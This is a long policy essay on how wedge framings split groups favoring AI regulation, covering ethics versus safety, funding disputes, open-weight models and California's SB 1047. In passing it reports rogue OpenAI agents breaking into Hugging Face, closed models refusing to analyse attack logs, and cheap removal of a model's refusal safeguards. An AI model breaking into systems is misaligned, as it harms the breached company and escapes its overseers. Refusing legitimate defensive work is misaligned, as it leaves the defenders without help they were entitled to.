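# Wedge framings that split coalitions favoring AI regulation, and who gains from them

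## What a wedge framing is and how it can defeat a measure most people favor

A wedge framing describes an issue in a way that makes people who agree on one question split over another. The best-known examples come from elections. Princeton University Press, the publisher of *The Persuadable Voter*, names abortion, gay marriage and immigration as wedge issues that American presidential campaigns now use routinely. Wedge framings can also split a legislature, where a bill needs a fixed number of votes and can lose them over a question its drafters never meant to raise.

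Some people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence think this has happened to them. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) argued that two groups with a shared interest in regulation were attacking each other so much that they were helping to "clear the field for tech lobbyists". Whether they are right depends on who the groups are and what, if anything, they had agreed on.

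### The groups and the framings

The pro-regulation coalition, meaning the groups that favor binding rules on AI whether or not they work together, has varied priorities. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics camp focus on harms AI already does, such as bias, surveillance and labor abuses. The AI safety camp focuses on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Open-source developers publish software that anyone may use and change, and many of them accept rules on how companies use AI but resist rules on publishing a model. Unions want limits on automation and on monitoring at work. Child-safety groups want rules for the chatbots and companion apps that minors use.

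Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes two populist groups. The left-leaning group thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology, and the right-leaning group shares its suspicion of big technology companies. The two can act as allies. In the November 2026 elections, both were on the same side when voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry.

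Three framings could divide this crowd. The first, ethics versus safety, shifts the debate from whether to regulate to whose harms come first. To people worried about discrimination, a bill on catastrophic risk can then look like a distraction, while those worried about extinction can see a bill on discrimination as trivial. The second, open versus closed, concerns whether developers release a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it, or let users reach it only through the developer's service. Under this framing, a rule aimed at a few large developers looks like a threat to everyone who builds on published models. The third, innovation versus caution, sets regulation against economic growth and the race with China. Gage finds that view among the venture capitalists and technology executives of what she calls the Tech Right. It can also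 pull away people who would like rules on AI but fear a foreign rival more.

### One conflict displaces another

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider gave the classic account of the idea behind wedge framings. In *The Displacement of Conflicts*, Schattschneider (1960) describes a circle that represents everyone in politics, divided into two sides by a line, AB. If a second line, CD, is drawn at an angle to AB instead, some former allies end up on opposite sides and a different majority wins, even though nobody has moved. Schattschneider writes that "conflicts compete with each other." The two conflicts cannot both run at full strength, because each requires people to ally with some of their opponents in the other.

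A group may therefore have more to fear from a change of subject than from its declared opponents. Schattschneider's *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) calls this a "flank attack" by bigger and often irrelevant competitors for the public's attention. The 1960 chapter gives an example from the 1890s, when farmers in the West and the South joined in the Populist movement. Politicians revived the old hostility between the country's regions, and the movement split along regional lines. Groups on both sides of the split gained. The conservatives who ran the South kept their monopoly there, and the right wing of the Republican Party took control of the North and West.

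Schattschneider did not think anyone could replace one conflict with another at will. People try to create millions of issues, and nearly all of these attempts fail. A new conflict has to be more intense than the old one, and it spreads more easily if people already dislike the existing alignment. That dislike makes wedges harder to detect, because the easiest alliances to split are the ones that already have real divisions.

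William Riker, another political scientist, worked out how this happens when people vote. He called it heresthetics, the art of changing the conditions of a choice. Unlike rhetoric, which tries to change minds, heresthetics exploits attitudes the audience already has so that potential losers might win, as Drew, Endo and Noguchi explain it. The usual method is to add a second dimension, meaning another standard by which to judge the same proposal.

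The running example in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) is how the Constitutional Convention of 1787 chose a method for electing the president. For most of that summer the delegates preferred election by the national legislature. On August 24 John Rutledge of South Carolina, who was part of that majority, moved that the two houses elect the president in a joint ballot. The motion carried, seven states to four. But the small states had won equal representation in the Senate in July, by a single state's vote, and in a joint ballot the larger House would outvote the Senate. Their delegates began judging the plan by its effect on their own power rather than as a method of election.

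Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania, who wanted a president independent of the legislature and had been losing on that point, saw an opening. He moved for electors chosen by the people and lost by one state, five to six. He then moved for electors without specifying who would choose them, and the vote tied. The deadlocked convention later handed the matter to a committee that included many Morris sympathizers, and the committee invented the Electoral College. Riker thinks election by the legislature would probably have survived if Rutledge had kept quiet.

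### A vote in a chamber of 100

In an invented example, a bill to regulate AI needs 51 votes in a 100-member legislature, and 60 members favor it. Of those 60, 25 care most about present harms, 20 about catastrophic risk and 15 about keeping AI development open. Someone then persuades ten of the 15 that the bill is an attack on open development. The bill fails with 50 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about regulating AI.

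The bill had nine votes to spare, so the framing had to move at least ten to defeat it. It could do that by persuading two-thirds of the smallest group, without reaching the public or most of the bill's supporters.

The obvious fix is to exempt open models. Suppose the sponsors do that and all ten members come back, but 12 of the 20 who worry about catastrophe think the exemption makes the bill worthless and leave. The new version gets 48 votes.

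| Members who care most about | Number | Votes for the original bill | Votes after the framing | Votes for a version that exempts open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Catastrophic risk | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Open development | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| (opposed to regulation) | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 50 | 48 |

Now both versions lose to no bill at all, in a chamber where 60 members want one.

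Something close to this happened in Congress in 1956, when the House took up a bill to help states build schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell Jr. of New York proposed denying the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. The House adopted his amendment on July 5, by 225 to 192 (Voteview, *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*). *The Powell Amendment*, an article published that year, included a prediction that the condition would cost the bill its southern votes in the Senate and kill it there, but the House itself then voted the bill down. Powell had a serious reason for the condition, since schools built for segregation would be in the wrong places once desegregation came.

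Cases like that are rare, though, or at least hard to prove. Political scientists use the term "killer amendment" for a change that makes a bill with majority support fail, and they have found fewer than ten likely ones in the congressional record. Of 76 alleged killer amendments from the Congresses of the mid-1990s, none could be shown to have defeated its bill. Riker admitted that a single anecdote could not establish a general rule. Epstein and Shvetsova (2002) note in *Heresthetical Maneuvering on the U.S. Supreme Court* that scholars had asked whether the whole theory was one man's idiosyncrasy. The worked example therefore shows that a framing can defeat a popular bill, but not how often this happens.

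### What the research on voters adds

There is more data on voters than on legislators. In the book that made wedge issues a research subject, the political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields studied "persuadable voters," people who disagree with their own party on an issue that matters to them personally, such as anti-abortion Democrats. According to the University of Arkansas' *In a 'My Campaign' Era, Wedge Issues Trump National Interests*, they estimated that such people made up roughly a quarter of the voting public in 2004. They also found that candidates raise divisive issues more readily when they know a lot about voters' preferences and can aim their messages narrowly. A reviewer for the political science site Good Authority notes from the book that wedge issues hardly appear in mass media campaigns and are much more common in direct mail.

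It is unclear whether wedge framings decide elections. Hillygus and Shields estimated that 2.8 million voters in the 16 battleground states of 2004 switched to the other party's candidate, while George W. Bush's margin in those states was about 200,000. But the Good Authority reviewer points out that the estimate does not separate Republican defectors from Democratic ones. If they split evenly, the net effect was zero. The reviewer also notes that 89% of Democrats and 93% of Republicans stayed loyal that year. Similarly, evidence that a framing of AI regulation moved some people would not be enough to show that it changed a result.

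### Bootleggers and Baptists

A coalition can also contain people who want the same rule for very different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors shut for the day. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle made the stronger claim that lasting social regulation needs both groups, since neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. The two groups also care about different parts of the law. Baptists might well back a ban on Sunday drinking, but bootleggers want a ban only on legal sales.

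Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (Guzman, 2023). He described the Baptists as people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from competition by startups and open source. "The problem with the Bootleggers is that they win," Andreessen wrote, and he thought this held even where the Baptists were right.

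Yandle's theory describes who supports a rule, and Andreessen turned it into a reason to stop supporting one. His argument gives people who favor regulation but distrust large companies grounds to suspect their allies. A wedge framing works this way whether or not the suspicion is correct, though there is evidence that AI firms have bent rules in their own favor. Andreessen also stretched the theory by counting salaried safety researchers and ethicists as bootleggers because someone pays them. Yandle's bootleggers profit from restrictions on their competitors, and a researcher's salary does not depend on such restrictions. Andreessen's own interests are open to the same question, since his venture capital firm makes its money from startups.

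### Five questions to put to a case

Quarrels among allies are ordinary, and most of them are not wedges. Five questions help to tell the difference:

1. Did the groups agree on a specific measure beforehand?
2. What frame did someone put on it?
3. Who withdrew support?
4. Who gained?
5. Did anyone who gained sponsor the frame?

The first four questions have clear answers for the convention of 1787. A majority of states had backed election by the legislature, the frame was the power of the small states, New Jersey was among those that changed sides, and Morris gained. The answer to the fifth is no, because Rutledge introduced the second dimension and lost by it. Morris used a disagreement he had not started, over something the small states truly cared about. In 1956, too, the person who proposed the condition was not the obvious winner, since the defeat suited people who opposed any federal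 aid to schools.

So the fact that a group gains from a framing is poor evidence that it sponsored it, and direct evidence is scarce. Lobbying disclosures, the legally required reports of who paid whom to lobby, on what subject and for how much, leave out the arguments the lobbyists used. Narrowly aimed messages leave few public traces. Even a documented payment may not show that the funder created an opinion, because a company can pay to spread the views of people who already held them. Paid and unpaid advocates often use the same words. Outsiders can answer the fifth question with confidence mostly in cases where internal papers came out, as with Project Sunrise, a tobacco company's plan to divide its opponents. Without such papers, a researcher can often show that someone exploited a disagreement, but only rarely that someone paid to create it.

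The groups that favor regulating AI may simply disagree, in which case there was no coalition to split. Schneier on Security's 2023 essay *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* makes a good case for this reading. It describes doomsayers who fear extinction, reformers who fight present injustice and warriors who talk about China and national security, and it treats their dispute as a struggle over power and resources. The reformers in this account understand the doomsayers but think that talk of distant catastrophe takes regulators' attention away from people whom AI is hurting today, and they would think so even if no company stood to benefit.

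In the invented chamber, the 15 members who care about open development may never have favored the bill. They may have told a pollster that they favored "regulating AI", which could mean almost anything, and then disliked the bill when they read its text. In that case, the bill had 45 votes from the start and no framing was needed to defeat it.

Arnold and Toner reply, in effect, that the overlap is real. They list measures that the ethics and safety camps could each support for their own reasons, including outside audits of AI companies, a public system for tracking AI incidents, disclosure requirements and clear liability for harm. The list is plausible, but it doesn't show that both camps actually supported these measures. Showing that would require a dated record from before the framing took hold, such as a joint letter, shared testimony or votes for a particular text.

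## Coalition history: ethics versus safety

The ethics and safety camps had their first widely reported fight in the spring of 2023, over an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit in the AI safety camp that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs would not agree quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium.

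Most of the letter's other requests would also have suited people who weren't worried about extinction. The signers asked for new regulatory authorities, watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, auditing and certification, and liability for harm that AI causes. The institute cited a dozen works to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. The first in the alphabetical list was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper from the AI ethics camp about the harms of large language models.

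On March 31, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticized the letter, which had cited their paper. They agreed with a number of its recommendations and had proposed watermarking themselves in 2021. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, blames the harms of automated systems on the people and companies that deploy them, and calls on regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

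Mitchell went further in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI" (the Future of Life Institute). Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million.

Within ten days, two groups had both asked in writing for watermarking, yet they quarreled over which danger should justify the rules, without industry having to provoke them.

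The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but that number is poor evidence of a coalition's size. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* noted that early signatures included fake ones from Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, and that the institute had to start checking names. Even a real signature doesn't show that the signer would support a particular bill.

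The second letter, dated May 30, was a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signers, among them OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. The letter proposed no policy, so nobody could test the signers' sincerity by asking whether they supported one. It also put the heads of companies that would be regulated on the same list as the safety camp, which was what critics of the first letter had suspected.

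### The investigations into philanthropic money

That summer, reporters began to ask who had paid for the safety camp's rapid growth. The Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a reprinted Washington Post investigation, reported nearly half a billion dollars in Open Philanthropy funding for think tanks, research, prizes and scholarships. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started the foundation, which made existential risk from AI a priority in 2016. The wife and brother-in-law of its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Gebru told the Post that the conversation was "just hijacked."

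Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, answered that harms such as algorithmic racism deserve a robust response. But he said they share a root cause with the theoretical risks, since in both cases AI systems fail to behave as their programmers intended. He added that others had given the theoretical risks too little attention. Gebru would reject the claim of a shared root cause, because if the harm comes from what companies choose to do with a system, a system that works exactly as intended can still cause it.

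Politico followed in October with a report on Congress, which Lazzaro (2023) summarized for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows on staff. Senator Richard Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress toward distant risks and away from immediate rules that would bind tech companies.

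The arrangement was real, and voters had good reason to want to know about it, but its effect is less clear. Lazzaro names no rule on immediate harms that a senator dropped because of a fellow. By 2024 at least one of these senators, Young, had taken a position safety advocates would not want, telling Politico that he was "apprehensive about constraining innovation." Even if the safety camp had hijacked the conversation, it got no law out of it. Schumer's inquiry ended in a document that, as Arnold and Toner describe it, recommended little beyond more investment in AI.

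The last of the investigations appeared in February 2024. Schonauer's short notice of it, *Trending* (2024), says that two nonprofits funded by tech billionaires had begun to lobby Washington directly over extinction risk, and that many critics saw this as a smokescreen for heading off regulation and competition. The blog post *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* objected that the report left out what the other side spends. The two groups each spent about $100,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023. By Lazzaro's figures, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022, about 86 times the two groups' combined spending per quarter. The comparison is rough because the companies' total covers every subject they lobby on.

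### Which companies does each argument help?

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways that talk of extinction can benefit AI companies. It suggests that a company's product is very powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. It gives executives a leading part in the debate over regulation, and it can produce rules so burdensome that only large firms can follow them. A company can also call for regulation of some future system while the ones it sells today escape. Sincere academics and campaigners may still help it do this, so the ethics camp's case doesn't depend on anyone lying.

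Some evidence at the time pointed to something like this. *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) observed that major companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that "end-of-days hype" surrounded firms whose technology already enabled wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. OpenAI said publicly that it wanted regulation but lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act.

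Much of the reply to this came later, including *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which pointed out that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers outside the companies share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half put at least a 10% chance on human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. This is a strong answer to the claim that executives invented the risk to sell software, but a weaker one to Bristow and colleagues, because a sincere belief can also be profitable. Andreessen's "bootleggers and Baptists" argument likewise paired sincere belief with profit.

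Dismissing future risk can be just as useful to a company. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written in 2024 by someone who identifies with the safety community, quotes Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, who wanted less focus on "speculative future risks" and more on "current problems", such as whether people can detect AI-generated content. The article casts doubt on Meta's concern for present harms and suggests that keeping advocates of regulation at odds is a good way to prevent any regulation.

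That reading is plausible, but a quotation can't prove it. Clegg was repeating an argument that Gebru, Bender and others had made long before for their own reasons, so at most he exploited an existing disagreement. His example was also an odd wedge, since labeling synthetic content was the measure both sides had endorsed in March 2023.

Other opponents of regulation rejected both camps. Arnold and Toner quote a Big Tech executive who wanted no regulation "until we see some meaningful harm that is actually happening", which dismisses both the ethics camp's evidence and the safety camp's forecasts. They also describe a venture capitalist's manifesto that lists both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

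All these arguments assume that attention is scarce, so discussing extinction leaves less of it for discrimination. Researchers have since tested that assumption with surveys. The answer matters more than anyone's motives, because if the two concerns don't compete for attention, neither camp is helping industry by talking about its own.

### Were they ever one movement?

In July 2023 Bender published a post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". Her objection, which Bristow and colleagues cite, is that a schism is a split within a single body, and the ethics and safety camps had never been one movement.

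The history largely supports her. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. AI safety has roots in mid-twentieth-century problems of control and in a community that wants to prevent human extinction. In many cases the two groups had barely interacted, and co-authorship studies also suggest they were largely separate. They also disagree on a question of fact. The safety camp generally thinks that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that people cannot control, while in 2024 much of the ethics camp thought this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Bender has not softened her position since, and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies at all.

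But a wedge framing can split groups that were never friends, as long as they support the same measure. The Baptists and the bootleggers had no common history either, yet both wanted bars closed on Sunday, and a politician who split them could still have opened the bars. Bender's objection therefore refutes the claim that a single community split, but leaves open whether a quarrel between two separate communities kept them from winning rules that both wanted.

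### The rules both camps backed

The ethics and safety camps supported the same policies more often than their public quarrels suggest. According to Transformer, both backed the EU's AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order is a good example of how to hold such a coalition together, because it covered harms in housing, work and education and also set technical protocols for the most capable ("frontier") models.

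Bristow and colleagues list open letters that drew support from both the ethics and safety camps. One set asked the EU to cover general-purpose AI in its AI Act, another asked for limits on non-consensual deepfakes, and a third asked for legal protection for researchers who test AI systems independently. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

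Arnold and Toner wanted to build on this. The table compares their six proposals with the pause letter, the safety camp's best-known dated list of demands.

| Measure | What Arnold and Toner suggest | Was it in the 2023 pause letter? |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in government | Better pay, properly funded agencies, faster hiring | Partly: new and capable regulators |
| Measurement of risks | Reproducible tests in place of improvised ones | Partly: public money for safety research |
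| Outside audits | Certification of AI that federal agencies buy, and a public body to oversee the auditors | Yes |
| Incident tracking | A public system with powers to investigate | No |
| Disclosure | Training data, internal test results, risk management practices | Partly: tracking of highly capable systems |
| Liability | A federal process to decide who pays for harm | Yes |

The two camps want each measure for different reasons. A civil rights group might want test results to find out whether a hiring tool rejects Black applicants, while a safety researcher might want them as early warning of a dangerous ability. Both need the company to hand over the results. Arnold and Toner explain that current tests are poor for either purpose because companies can choose the few figures that make them look good and outsiders can't reproduce the rest.

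There is less evidence of what the ethics camp supported. "Stochastic Parrots" calls for transparency, which covers disclosure. For audits and liability, the main evidence is Arnold and Toner's claim that people in both camps already agreed, though on liability only "in broad strokes". Broad agreement can break down over specifics, as in the invented chamber of 100 members, where 60 favored regulation until they had to vote on a text.

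Some people in the ethics camp would also turn down the offer even if they liked every item. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, made the best argument for refusing. Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of civil rights under President Truman. Truman's administration promised Black Americans a right to safety from "lawless violence". According to Murakawa, this made lawful violence more legitimate, and a campaign against racist violence became a program to modernize the police. Chen feared that "safe AI" would have a similar result, with activists winning audits and reporting requirements but losing the chance to challenge the surveillance and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

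Chen's argument shows that modest rules such as audits and reports, which make up most of the list in the table, can crowd out bigger ones. But it doesn't identify a bigger AI rule that could have been adopted in 2023. If there wasn't one, the choice was between modest rules and no rules.

Judged by the five questions, the ethics-versus-safety split looks weak as a wedge. The camps agreed on several measures, but only after years of tension between them. The frame set present harms against speculative ones. There is no well-documented case of a group withdrawing support from a bill because of it, and both camps kept supporting the two largest measures of the period. Companies that wanted no federal law gained from the outcome, though it might have been the same without the split. Clegg used the frame, but nobody has produced evidence that Meta or any other company paid to create it.

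That verdict warrants caution. Letters don't show who declined to sign because of the other signatories, and joint campaigns that never started leave no documents. Press reports have the opposite bias because the press favors conflict, and Bristow and colleagues think that both traditional and social media overstate this one. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, so outsiders can't check every grievance they describe.

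### From whose harms to whose money

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried a broader appeal. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed. The early signers ranged from Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist. The range from left to right is remarkable, but it is little evidence of support from the ethics camp, whose dispute with the institute was never partisan. The institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 comes closer to that camp's concerns, warning about the replacement of workers and about power in unaccountable institutions.

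By then the argument had moved to funding. Semafor's *Anthropic donates to super PAC focused on AI safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had given $20 million to a political group that favors regulation. In September, Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) alleged that allies of the company were behind organizations that warn about AI.

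The most pointed version concerns outside evaluators. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, published a letter on how such evaluators should work inside AI companies. One of its conditions was that they be "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) asked whether the forum's members would meet that condition. He found that many of them belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations. People also move between these groups, their funders and the labs. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropy that funds such groups.

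Part of this worry comes from inside the safety camp. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the effective altruists' forum, discusses the prospect that Anthropic's staff and founders will soon fund the organizations meant to oversee it. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of such money depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. This creates a conflict of interest, because evaluators know that a donor whose fortune is in a company's shares will have less to give away if their report lowers the share price. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* also criticized Public First Action, a group that wants AI companies to be more open, for passing on at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors.

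Some safety groups have nevertheless attacked these companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), investigated a breach of the company Hugging Face by rogue OpenAI agents. This is only a moderate test of Redwood's independence, since its funder's closest ties are to OpenAI's rival, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement, passed a harder test. On November 18, ahead of Anthropic's initial public offering, it joined a public statement against the company's safety branding, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

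The Hugging Face breach also blurs the old division between the camps, because an AI agent breaking into a company is both a loss-of-control problem and an active harm. Mitchell was working at Hugging Face when she objected that the pause letter ignored active harms.

The funding argument has spread beyond the people who first made it. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the head of Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, who complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" and said it would make America lose the race. Gebru and her colleagues questioned the safety camp's donors because they wanted stricter rules on companies, while Build American AI does so for the opposite reason. This is the best example in the dispute of industry exploiting a disagreement it did not start.

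Companies can also borrow causes from the camp focused on present harms, such as child safety, without activists knowing who the sponsor is. Futurism reported that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the Safe AI Coalition, which asked activist groups to endorse child-safety proposals. The proposals closely resembled legislation that OpenAI had backed in California and that would have protected AI companies from liability. The organizers who signed up said nobody had told them OpenAI was behind the coalition.

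Both camps asked for independent audits before they began to argue about who is independent, and that argument now threatens the proposal they most agreed on. Arnold and Toner proposed a public body to oversee auditors and keep the audits rigorous. It would also have the power to answer Bak-Coleman's question, because a government could require evaluators to disclose their donors and bar those with a stake in the company they inspect.

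## Coalition history: open versus closed models

The quarrel over open models became part of a fight over one bill, California's SB 1047, unlike the quarrel between the ethics and safety camps, which never centered on a particular text. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What is at stake when a developer publishes weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. A company that keeps the file on its own servers can refuse a dangerous request, close an abuser's account or fix a fault for every user at once. Once it publishes the file, it can do none of this to the copies other people hold, and it can't recall them. Supporters of open weights acknowledge this. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter against restrictions, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that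 modified versions are hard to trace.

Safeguards are also easy to remove. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its weights, so anyone who has the weights can adjust them again. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report, lowering the refusal rate of the Chinese company Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% cost an estimated $4,400.

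On the other side, a startup or university can run a published model on its own machines, adapt it, and avoid paying a large company for every use. The supplier can't cut off access or raise the price. Researchers can look inside the model and change it to see what happens. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said he was "very worried" about researchers losing access to Chinese open models (Prior, 2026, *Nvidia And Tech Giants Push For Open-Weight AI*).

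Defenders against cyberattacks may need open models too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial closed models. The closed models refused on security grounds, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Hugging Face turned to open models that it could run itself.

The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The industry letter's signers think it does, at least in cybersecurity, where many teams can find and repair flaws. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defense would take years to build. Both could be right about their own examples, in which case the answer depends on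 what a particular model can do. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

### Why it divides people who distrust the same companies

Distrust of large AI companies can lead people to support or oppose publishing model weights. People who fear that a few firms will control the technology see published weights as a remedy, because anyone can then run the model. Those who fear that firms will release dangerous products and avoid the consequences may see publication as the easiest way for firms to do that. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for work on modern AI, took the second view in 2024, writing that a developer can't remedy irreversible harm with "a trivial box-checking exercise" such as forbidding illegal activity in its terms of service.

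The ethics camp is also divided over open models. People who audit models for racial bias benefit from having the weights, but those who campaign against non-consensual sexual images may want a company to be able to cut off the people who make them, which it cannot do when those people run the model on their own computers.

A company's business model is a better guide to its position on open models than the principles it cites. Axios points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model because each one creates demand for its chips, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from models that only they can supply. A company that gives its model away may therefore be protecting its profits as much as one that charges for it.

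### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It covered only models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI.

The final text required these developers to protect a model against theft and unsafe modification, and to be able to shut it down completely (Kohler 2024, *All Eyes on Sacramento*). Before releasing a model, they had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and put safeguards in place. They also had to publish a redacted safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents. Audits, incident reports and disclosure are three of the six measures that Arnold and Toner list as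 common ground, so the bill was a fair test of whether that agreement would last.

Two of its provisions threatened open developers in particular. The first was the shutdown requirement. No developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a duty to be able to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of any covered model. The second concerned fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a new purpose. Small companies often fine-tune open models, and they feared that modifying a covered model would give them the same duties as its maker.

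Wiener amended the bill on both points. The shutdown duty then applied only to models "controlled by the developer", and a company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent Wiener the most detailed list of objections on August 2, shortly before the last major round of amendments. Comparing that list with the final text shows how far he went to meet its objections.

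| Objection in the letter of August 2 | What the final bill did | How much of the objection remained |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who modifies a covered model falls under the law, whatever the cost | Set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning | Little for startups; the original developer still had duties for cheaper modifications |
| The shutdown duty reaches models outside the developer's control | Limited it to models the developer controls | Little for published copies; customers of a hosted model could still lose it |
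| Executives risk prosecution for perjury over uncertain forecasts | Removed the criminal penalties | None |
| A new state division can change the thresholds without limits | Replaced the division with a nine-member board and gave the updating of computing thresholds to an existing agency | Some |
| "Reasonable assurance" against harm is too vague | Changed the standard to "reasonable care" | Some; courts know the term, but it sets no fixed test |
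| The state should penalize misuse instead of regulating development | Kept the duties on developers | All |

The amendments answered most of the objections about startups but left the main worry of anyone who publishes a very large model. If a stranger spent $50,000 to strip out the model's safeguards, the stranger owed no duties as a developer, while the company that published it still had to show that it had taken reasonable care against such changes. Kohler reports that Wiener described this as encouraging developers to reduce risks "upstream". A company like Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, would be answerable for modifications it couldn't see or stop. A supporter of the bill would reply that nobody else could prevent the harm, and that hobbyists don't train models costing $100 million.

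Some of the arguments in the Andreessen Horowitz letter were weak even before the amendments. To show that the thresholds would soon cover startups, the firm counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. But that threshold applied to further training of a model the law already covered, and all three were original models, which had a higher threshold of 10^26. The firm also noted that many startups had raised well over $100 million, but a startup can raise that much without spending it on training one model.

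### Who lined up, and on whose grounds

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which works on corporate power and the cost of living. Hinton and Bengio backed it. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, asked for changes, got some of them and then gave what Kohler calls "measured support".

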